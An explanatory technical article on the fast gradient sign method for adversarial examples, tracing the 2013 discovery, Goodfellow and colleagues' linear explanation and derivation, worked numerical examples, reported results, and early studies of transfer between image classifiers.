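# The fast gradient sign method for adversarial examples: how it works, why it transfers, and its use beyond image classifiers

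## Before 2014: the discovery of adversarial examples and the terms needed to follow it

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in December 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. On an image, the method adds or subtracts the same small amount at every pixel, depending on the sign of a derivative.

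A year before FGSM, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small to see could make good image classifiers fail. The same altered image often caused errors in a second classifier that had not been used to make it. Their method for finding such images was slow, and existing explanations did not account well for why the images worked on other classifiers. FGSM came out of an attempt to find a faster method and a better explanation.

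### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier is a function that maps an input to one label from a fixed set. For an image, the input is a list of pixel values, x, which researchers usually scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in many of the early experiments, each image is 28 pixels on a side, so x has 784 entries. A small colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so its x can have more than 100,000 entries.

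The classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. In a neural network, the input passes through a chain of layers to produce these scores. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers, the weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The weights and the other adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, θ. In most networks a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities or as the network's confidence.

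The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network's output is for an input x whose correct label is y. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 when the network assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when it assigns 0.1.

The loss depends on both the network's weights and the input image. Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which has one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation computes the weight gradients from the last layer back to the first, and continuing the calculation back to the pixels gives the input gradient.

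Suppose a small linear model computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with weights (2, −1, 1) and pixels (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), so that s = 0.8. The derivative of s with respect to the weights is the pixel values, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The derivative with respect to the pixels is the weights, (2, −1, 1), and it would be the same for any other image. In a deep network the input gradient generally varies from one image to the next, and how much it varies matters a good deal for any attack that relies on a single gradient.

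### How large is a small change?

The perturbation, η, is the altered input minus the clean one. Changing a three-pixel grey image from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.90) gives η = (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its max norm, written L∞ or ‖η‖∞, is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, here 0.04. Its Euclidean norm, written L2 or ‖η‖₂, is the ordinary length of the vector, here √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

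If all three pixels move by 0.04, to (0.24, 0.46, 0.94), the max norm is still 0.04, but the Euclidean norm rises to 0.04 × √3, or about 0.069. The gap widens with the size of the image. A perturbation that moves each of n pixels by ε has Euclidean length ε√n, which is 28ε for a 28 × 28 MNIST digit. A bound of 0.1 therefore allows very different perturbations under the two norms, and figures from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same norm.

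The experimenter sets a limit, written ε (epsilon), on the size of the perturbation. Under the max norm, each pixel may change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the permitted images fill a box around the clean image. Under the Euclidean norm they fill a ball, and a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the max norm by arguing that an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, about 0.004, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Neither norm measures what people notice. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large perturbation under both norms, though hardly anybody would see the difference.

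This can be turned into a search problem in two ways. One is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as the 2013 search did. The other, which FGSM uses, is to fix ε and look for the perturbation within that limit that does the most damage. Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that the first approach suits studying a model's sensitivity and the second suits testing its security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the point of misclassification.

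### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only what an ordinary user sees, which is the label or perhaps a confidence score. Biggio and Roli point out that such an attacker still knows something about the model. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows at least that its makers trained it on pictures of animals.

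That much knowledge may be enough for an indirect attack. The attacker trains or downloads some other model for the same task, computes a perturbation on it with full access, and submits the altered input to the model under attack. The first of these is the source model and the second the receiving model. When the perturbation works on the receiving model too, it has transferred. (Biggio and Roli call the source model a surrogate.)

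Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, so the attacker can raise the loss on the correct one. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong label, usually by lowering the loss computed for that label. For instance, an attacker might want a face recognition system to mistake an intruder for a particular employee. Untargeted attacks are easier because there are more ways to succeed. If there are only two labels, the two types of attack are the same, because there is only one wrong label to produce.

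### The 2013 experiments

Biggio and Roli trace research on evading classifiers back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used input gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors, including neural networks.

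According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was studying what deep networks had learned, not security. The group looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected the change to be visible, such as a different background or object shape. Instead, the label changed while the picture looked the same.

The search worked as follows. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the network assigns l to x + r, while every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This last condition is the "box constraint", and it keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement on the label with a penalty and minimised

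c·|r| + J(θ, x + r, l)

under the same box constraint. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second pulls the output towards l. The constant c sets the balance between them: if it is too large, the perturbation shrinks to nearly nothing and the label does not change, and if it is too small, the label changes but so does the picture. They therefore had to search over c as well.

For each value of c they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and choose its next step. Every step needs at least one forward and backward pass through the network, so a single adversarial example takes many gradient computations, repeated for several values of c. This is tolerable for a few hundred images but a serious obstacle to making fresh adversarial examples throughout a training run. Goodfellow and colleagues give this as the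 reason such training had not been practical.

The search succeeded for every image on every network the group tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. AlexNet labelled every picture in one set of altered ImageNet photographs an ostrich, though each looked the same as its original.

The MNIST results show that the direction of a perturbation mattered more than its size. For one network, the group made adversarial digits with a root-mean-square change of 0.063 per pixel (a Euclidean norm of roughly 1.8), and the network classified none of them correctly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

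The group also tried each adversarial example on networks other than its source, some of which differed in their number of layers, initial weights or regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely). In a harder test, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained different networks on each. In both tests, a considerable share of the adversarial examples transferred, far more than expected from random noise, though the share varied with the pair of models.

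### Why the early explanations did not fit

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the cause of adversarial examples had been "a mystery" and called the existing explanations speculative. The leading one was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear. A function built from many nonlinear layers can in principle change abruptly between two neighbouring points, so a network might classify a nearly identical copy of a dog image as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. There is a rational number as close as one likes to any real number, but a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. Similarly, a test set would practically never contain an adversarial example, although one lay next to almost every test image.

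Shortly before, researchers had regarded nonlinearity as a protection. In a 2013 study quoted by Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear malware detector, and they credited the detector's nonlinear transformation. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, which made it a poor test, and a gradient-based attack later defeated such detectors.

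The other popular explanation was overfitting, perhaps made worse by too little regularisation and model averaging. A network with many parameters can fit its training images with a contorted boundary between labels, which leaves pockets of the wrong label close to ordinary images. Goodfellow (2017) later illustrated this explanation in a lecture, alongside his own rival account, in which the boundary is too straight. However, the networks showed little sign of overfitting in the usual sense. In November 2014 a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the 2013 paper, and the speaker noted in the slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), that the networks did well on new images from the same source, which an overfitted model should not do.

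The speaker was also unhappy with the paper's idea of looking at each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change can grow between input and output. The group could only put an upper limit on this number, and it describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, not just near a given photograph. David Choi, an audience member, wondered whether the problem might be common to spaces with very many dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points in a label's region may lie close to the region's edge.

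Transfer was harder to explain. If adversarial examples sit in stray pockets, the locations of those pockets should depend on chance details of training, such as which images were in the training set and what the initial weights were. A second network trained with different images and initial weights should have its pockets elsewhere, so a perturbation computed precisely for the first network should miss them. The comparison with the rational numbers makes transfer even harder to explain, because it implies that adversarial examples are everywhere but only at exact locations. Goodfellow and colleagues added that when two models both misclassify an adversarial example, they often give it the same wrong label, and it is hard to see why two wildly nonlinear functions would do so.

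The 2013 paper's own tables also include a case that extreme nonlinearity cannot explain. A linear classifier on MNIST, with no hidden layers, had adversarial examples too, and some of the perturbations were about as small as those for the deeper networks.

These results don't completely rule out the early explanations. The test with two halves of MNIST rules out an effect that depends on individual training images, but both halves contain the same ten digits in the same style, and similar training procedures could distort different networks in similar ways. The results do mean that an explanation of transfer has to start from something that separately trained models have in common.

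## 2014: a single step derived from a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the linear classifier, the one case in the 2013 tables that extreme nonlinearity could not explain. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the effect of a small perturbation is simple to calculate. They then argued that deep networks behave enough like linear classifiers for the same calculation to work on them.

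### From a linear score to the loss of a network

With a perturbation η, the score w·x of a linear model becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

and only the last term depends on η. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel by at most ε. Pixel i contributes wᵢηᵢ, and the max norm limits every pixel separately, so the attacker can choose each ηᵢ without regard to the others. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Either way the pixel adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. The whole perturbation is η = ε·sign(w), where sign turns each number into +1, −1 or 0. The score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. (The paper prints the perturbation as sign(w) and leaves out the ε, but its figure for the rise, εmn for n weights of mean size m, includes it.)

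The loss of a deep network is not a weighted sum of pixels. Close to a given image, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)·η

Here the input gradient takes the place of w, and the same pixel-by-pixel argument gives

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

To use the fast gradient sign method, an attacker runs the network forward once, backpropagates once to the pixels, takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image. The method doesn't need the 2013 search over the constant c, which took many L-BFGS steps for each value of c. The paper describes the linear expansion as one "around the current value of θ", but θ stays fixed and only the input changes.

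Taking the sign discards the size of each derivative. A pixel with a gradient of 0.001 changes as much as a pixel with a gradient of 10, and a pixel stays the same only if its gradient is exactly zero. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes, ε in FGSM is therefore both the most a pixel may change and the amount it changes.

The Taylor approximation gets worse with distance from x. A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) puts the gap between the FGSM step and the worst perturbation in the box at order ε², so halving ε should cut the gap to about a quarter. The gap also depends on how sharply the loss curves, which the lemma doesn't quantify, so it can't be used to judge whether 0.25, for example, is a small step for a particular network. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification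 Attacks* that the method needs the local information at x to predict how the model behaves near x.

### A worked example with four pixels

Logistic regression is a linear model for two labels. It turns a score s into a probability for label 1 by the formula σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so it predicts label 1 whenever s is above zero. Suppose an image has four pixels and its correct label is 1, and the model has the weights in the first row of the table and no constant term. The clean score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.60, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.65.

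The loss is −ln σ(s), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is −(1 − σ(s))·w, or about −0.354w. To increase the loss, the attacker therefore shifts each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Clean value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.71 | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
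| FGSM change at ε = 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Altered value | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The absolute weights add up to 5, so the score falls by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, to −0.40. The probability of the correct label drops to 0.40, so the classifier now predicts the wrong label. The smallest ε that reduces the score to zero is 0.60/5 = 0.12.

The loss rises from 0.44 to 0.91, while the Taylor expansion predicts only 0.79 because it leaves out the loss's curvature. The direction is still the best one available, because the loss depends on the image only through the score, so the step that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues say that FGSM is exact for logistic regression and an approximation elsewhere.

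With ten labels, the method is no longer exact in general, even if the model is linear. Each label k has its own weight vector wₖ, and the best step from the correct label y towards k is ε·sign(wₖ − w_y). The input gradient is an average of the differences wₖ − w_y over the wrong labels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A step that follows the sign of this average may not be the best step towards any of them.

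### How the choice of norm determines the step

The derivation used the max norm at one point only, when it let the attacker choose each pixel separately. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, redid the calculation for a whole family of limits. The p-norm of η is (Σ|ηᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives the sum of absolute changes at p = 1, the Euclidean length at p = 2, and the max norm as p goes to infinity. Writing g for the input gradient, they maximised g·η subject to a p-norm of at most ε and obtained

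ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and every bracket becomes 1, which leaves ε·sign(g), the FGSM step. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step is ε·g/‖g‖₂, the gradient scaled to length ε, which is called the fast gradient method. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the bracket goes to zero for every pixel except the one with the largest gradient, which receives the whole of ε. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the same three solutions.

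In each case the linearised loss rises by ε‖g‖_q, and ‖g‖_q is called the dual norm of the p-norm. For the four-pixel classifier the three limits give these results:

| Limit on η | Step | Fall in score per unit of ε | Score at ε = 0.2 | ε that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | ε·sign(g) | 5 | −0.40 | 0.12 |
| Euclidean norm | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | 2.74 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| L1 norm | ε on the largest coordinate | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

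Each step in the table is the best one only under its own limit, so the table doesn't rank the attacks. An ε of 0.2 under the max norm allows a Euclidean length of 0.4, twice what the second row allows. When both steps have that length, the scaled gradient lowers the score by 1.10 and the sign step lowers it by 1.00.

The same reasoning applies beyond images and attacks. In optimisation, steepest descent takes the step that lowers a function fastest for a given step length, and that step depends on the norm used to measure length. A table in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) pairs the Euclidean norm with ordinary gradient descent, the max norm with sign descent, and the L1 norm with descent along one coordinate at a time. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) contains a short proof of the max-norm case for algorithms that train networks. The software library TensorFlow has a general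 function that takes a gradient and a norm and returns the maximising perturbation, and its documentation gives FGSM as an example.

Lyu and colleagues preferred the Euclidean step. Training with the sign step amounts to penalizing the L1 norm of the gradient, which they thought unnatural because this penalty does not treat all directions alike. MNIST digits altered with Euclidean perturbations looked unchanged at normal strength, but when the group magnified the perturbations tenfold, a 2 lost its bottom right corner and resembled a 7, a 3 was turning into an 8, and a 6 into a 5. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the sign perturbation for a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s did not look related to those digits to a person, probably in part because the sign gives barely relevant pixels the same weight as important ones. But the digits that changed shape came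 from a different model, a network with sigmoid units, so the contrast can't be attributed to the choice of norm alone.

### Targeted steps and clipping

FGSM as derived above is untargeted. The targeted form steps downhill on the loss for the desired label t:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Carlini and Wagner give the method in this form in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In the four-pixel example, which has only two labels, both formulas produce the same image.

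An appendix to the 2014 paper describes a one-step targeted attack that starts from random noise instead of photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues generated noise images, took one gradient step to raise the probability of a chosen label, and counted a success if the network then gave that label a probability of at least one half. The network had learned to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. A single step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten labels. They warned that the rate might drop with more labels, because a step towards one label may also raise the score of another.

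Adding η can push a pixel outside the valid range of 0 to 1. For example, a black background pixel at 0 may become −0.25. The 2014 formula does not include clipping, but implementations usually clip the altered image by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

An FGSM step clipped to the valid pixel range is still the best step for the linearised loss. The limit ε and the valid range together leave each pixel an interval of allowed values, and the clipped step moves the pixel to the end of that interval in the direction of the gradient's sign. However, clipping makes some changes smaller than ε. On MNIST, where most pixels are background, this could affect a large share of the image, so clipped and unclipped attacks with the same ε differ in strength. Iterative attacks also clip the perturbation because, unlike a single FGSM step, several steps together can move a pixel more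 than ε from its value in the clean image.

### Many small changes add up

With four pixels, each had to change by 0.12, which anybody would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues consider inputs with many more pixels. If a linear model has n weights with a mean absolute size of m, the worst perturbation of max norm ε shifts its score by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the max norm stays at ε.

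If a linear model has a mean weight size of 0.05, changing each pixel of an MNIST image by ε = 0.25 can shift the score by an average of 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per pixel, or 9.8 across all 784 pixels. In a logistic model, this lowers a score of 5 to −4.8 and the probability of label 1 from 99.3% to 0.8%.

If each pixel instead goes up or down by the same 0.25 at random, the contributions are equally large but mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The chosen signs therefore shift the score 28 times as far as a typical random pattern. This factor is the square root of the number of input values, so it would be 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

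This explains how a model can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a faint perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the effect as "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to the signal that lines up best with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger.

The shift grows in proportion to n only if the weights do not get smaller as images get larger. If the weights do shrink, the shift grows more slowly but is still larger than the one random noise produces. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the shift compares with the gap between the scores of the right and wrong labels, which the formula εmn does not include.

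Andrej Karpathy gave a smaller example in a 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. His classifier has ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight raises the score from −3 to 2, and the probability of label 1 from 5% to 88%. He also trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. To make it label a picture a goldfish, he added a fraction of the goldfish weights to the picture, which is a step along the gradient itself rather than its sign. The classifier was right on only about 3% of unaltered images, so fooling it is not very impressive, as Karpathy more or less concedes.

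Karpathy's more useful observation came from varying the strength of a penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the classifier was harder to fool and the altered pictures looked noticeably different from the originals, but its accuracy fell to 1.6%. With a very weak penalty, its accuracy was 2.8%, but nearly invisible changes produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. This is roughly what one would expect if the damage grows with m. He was unsure whether the result carries over to deeper models.

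### The worst-case loss for logistic regression

Since FGSM is exact for logistic regression, one can write down the model's loss under the worst permitted attack. The ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where y is the label, either 1 or −1, b is a constant added to the score w·x, and ζ is the softplus function, ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). Softplus is close to zero when z is far below zero and close to z when z is large, so the loss is small when w·x + b has the same sign as y and is far from zero.

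An attacker wants to make −y(w·x + b) as large as possible. The best perturbation is η = −εy·sign(w), which goes against the weights for label 1 and along them for label −1. In both cases it adds ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

For the four-pixel example this is ζ(0.2 × 5 − 0.6) = ζ(0.4), or 0.91, the same loss as before.

The formula printed in the 2014 paper, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), is correct only for y = 1. For an image with label −1 and a score of −0.6, which the model classifies correctly by the same margin as in the example, the clean loss is 0.44 and the attack should raise it to 0.91. The printed formula gives ζ(−1.6), or 0.18, which is lower than the clean loss. The error comes from a remark that the sign of the gradient is "just −sign(w)", which holds for label 1 but not for label −1. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) includes the label in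 the worst case, writing it as x − εy·sign(w).

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep weights small, but it sits inside the softplus. Once the model classifies an image correctly by a margin much larger than ε‖w‖₁, the softplus is nearly flat and the term has little effect on the weights, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking them regardless of the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do, and more so with many labels, because it treats the labels' scores as if a single perturbation could shift each one independently.

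*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* argues from the same formula that the term inside the softplus artificially widens the margin between the labels and risks overfitting, while weight decay pushes towards underfitting. It also objects that the 2014 paper reports no experiment with weight decay on the logistic model itself. The objection seems fair, since the theory is exact only for that model.

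### The 2014 results

The paper reports white-box attacks on several models. The softmax classifier in the table is a linear model with ten labels. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
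| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On clean images, the logistic model had a 1.6% error rate, and a maxout network of this kind misclassified about 1% of the digits.

The perturbation probably does more than make the images unreadable to the network, even though the two maxout error rates are close to the roughly 90% expected from guessing at random among ten labels. The networks gave their wrong answers with very high confidence, and in the 2013 experiments a network still classified half of the digits correctly under noise about four times as strong. The table also shows a limit of the single step. It fooled the linear softmax classifier on almost every digit, but the deep network still classified about one in ten correctly.

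The best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from the same year, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The figure also shows the sign pattern alone, as coloured static. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the static is amplified for display because it would be invisible at its real strength. The panda example shows that the method can work on a large network, but not how often, because the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet as a whole.

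### Why the values of ε are not comparable

The numbers 0.25, 0.1 and 0.007 are in different units, so we can't conclude from them that the ImageNet network was some 36 times as fragile as the MNIST network.

The MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 moved each pixel of a digit by a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Preprocessing had left the CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a change of 0.1 was a fifth of a standard deviation, and one can't convert it to grey levels without undoing the preprocessing. For GoogLeNet, 0.007 is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's number range, so each pixel of the panda moved by about one grey level.

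The argument that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the image format to store applies only to the panda example. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a different justification in a footnote. The digits are practically black and white, each pixel means "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read a digit when every pixel has moved by 0.25. That is reasonable, but "small" then means that people can still read the digit, whereas in the panda example it means that they can't see the change.

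The images also differ in size. If the panda image had 150,528 numbers, as is usual for ImageNet networks, changing each by one grey level would give a total change of about 590, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a total of 196. With weights of equal average size, the change to the panda would shift a linear score three times as far. Real networks need not have input gradients of equal size, so this only illustrates how a much smaller ε can be enough on a larger image.

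Adversarial examples can be closer to the original image than an FGSM step of ε = 0.25. The 2013 search fooled an MNIST network on every digit with a root-mean-square change of 0.063 per pixel, a quarter of that step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that FGSM was built for speed and should not be expected to find the closest adversarial examples.

Perturbations of the same Euclidean length can leave a digit legible or turn it into another one, depending on how the change is spread across the pixels. On MNIST, changing all 28 × 28 pixels by an ε of 0.25 gives a length of 0.25 × 28 = 7. In slides from 2017, Goodfellow gives 7 as the typical length and calls 3.96 small, but the same slide shows a perturbation of length 3.96 that changes which digit the image shows. A length of 3.96 is enough to turn about sixteen pixels from black to white, which can add a stroke.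 A max-norm limit of 0.25 prevents this because no pixel can move more than a quarter of the way from black to white.

### How well the paper tested its explanation

The arithmetic above proves that a linear model with enough inputs can have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also claim that linearity is the main reason deep networks have them. They point out that designers make networks close to linear on purpose, because such networks are easier to train. The rectified linear unit, the most common building block, leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for all others. Maxout units are also made of linear pieces. Sigmoid units follow an S-shaped curve, but researchers tune them to stay mostly in the middle of the S, where it is nearly straight.

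"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" treats the success of FGSM as evidence for its linear explanation. If a network's loss changed direction abruptly over short distances, the gradient at the clean image would be a poor guide to the loss after each pixel changed by a quarter of the brightness range. The gradient was a good enough guide on most digits, which counts against the idea that the networks are wildly nonlinear. It is weaker evidence that they are close to linear, because a loss can curve a good deal and still be high at the end of the step. The paper doesn't report a sharper test, which would compare the actual rise in the loss with the predicted rise, ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

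It does trace what happens along the way. The group took one image of a 4 and a maxout network, and moved the image along the FGSM direction, forwards and backwards, over a wide range of ε. For each position they plotted the ten scores before the softmax. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network answered correctly only in a narrow stretch around the clean image, and beyond it the wrong answers remained stable over long stretches. This is direct evidence against the comparison with the rational numbers, in which adversarial examples occupy only exact, isolated spots. (The paper bases its account of transfer on the same observation.)

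A maxout network consists of linear pieces, so its scores have to be piecewise linear along any line through the input space. A function made of very many short linear pieces can approximate any curve, so the straight lines are less informative than they look. The informative result is that there were few bends, but the paper shows this for only one image, one direction and one network, and does not count the bends.

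Another test used a shallow radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which is far from linear. It compares the image with stored templates, and its response is high near a template and falls off quickly in all directions. With ε = 0.25 the network had an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence was 1.2% on its mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The maxout network had been 97.6% confident when wrong. The linear explanation predicts this difference, because a linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data, while the response of an RBF unit dies away.

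Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. This would help a system that could decline to answer, but one that had to choose a label would still be wrong more than half the time. A single gradient step is also the best attack on a linear model but may be a poor one on a strongly curved model, so a lower error rate could partly reflect a weak attack. The nonlinear malware detector of 2013 had looked safe for a similar reason.

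The group tested how models behave far from the training data, without any attack. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to models trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a model assigned some digit a probability above one half. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax classifier did so on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. The contrast with the RBF network again fits the linear account, but noise images are far from any digit, so these errors do not establish how the models behave within 0.25 of a real one.

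Two further experiments tested rival explanations. One is that classifiers are vulnerable because they are usually trained to tell labels apart, not to learn what real images look like. A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, so it might detect that an altered image is unusual. The group tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, so generative training alone is not enough to prevent the problem. The group tested only one such model, however, and acknowledged that another kind of generative training might do better. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about linearity, because it counts against a rival explanation without measuring how linear the model's response is.

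The other rival explanation is that each network has its own quirks, which averaging many networks should cancel out. The group averaged twelve maxout networks with different random starting points and attacked the average. The error rate was 91.1%, slightly higher than for the single network in the table. This fits the view that the networks share a weakness, but all twelve had the same design and training data, so they may have shared their quirks too.

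Under the linear account, deep networks need not be vulnerable. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function, so in principle it can hold its score constant around each training image while giving different images different scores, which a linear model cannot do. Training may not find such a function, however. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks with RBF-like quadratic units, every version that was curved enough to resist the perturbations did badly even on its training images. They took this as a sign of a conflict between being easy to train and being hard to fool. From 2016 onwards, other researchers disputed whether linearity was the cause of the vulnerability.

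## 2014 to 2017: the first explanations and measurements of transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear account to explain transfer. They had to explain why a second model gets an altered image wrong and why it so often gives the same wrong label as the first.

### A shared linear classifier

They explain the first puzzle by arguing that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. To first order, a perturbation raises a model's loss whenever its dot product with the input gradient is positive. It must also be large enough to change the label, but it doesn't have to match the gradient closely. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions around an image, and an attacker who works on a different model needs only a roughly correct direction. By the same reasoning, one perturbation should work on many clean images.

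"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) proposed that different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label because neural networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. A linear classifier learns about the same weights from different samples of the same data, which the paper attributed to the ability of learning algorithms to generalise. If deep networks roughly share those weights, a step that makes one network mistake a 4 for a 9 should push the others towards 9 as well.

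To test this, the group made adversarial digits on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, which is not. On the digits that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. These figures depend partly on how often the second model makes any mistake. When both models were wrong, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's answer 84.6% of the time and the RBF network matched it 54.3% of the time. Dividing each model's first figure by its second shows that the softmax classifier also misclassified about 65% of the digits that the maxout network got wrong, and the RBF network about 29%.

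The linear softmax classifier repeated the deep network's mistakes more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network also agreed with the deep network far more often than the 11% expected from random guesses among nine wrong digits. It matched the softmax classifier's wrong answers about as often (53.6%), and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network itself behaves partly like a linear model. The reason may simply be that some digits look alike, so that almost any classifier would more readily mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The group claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the mistakes the models have in common.

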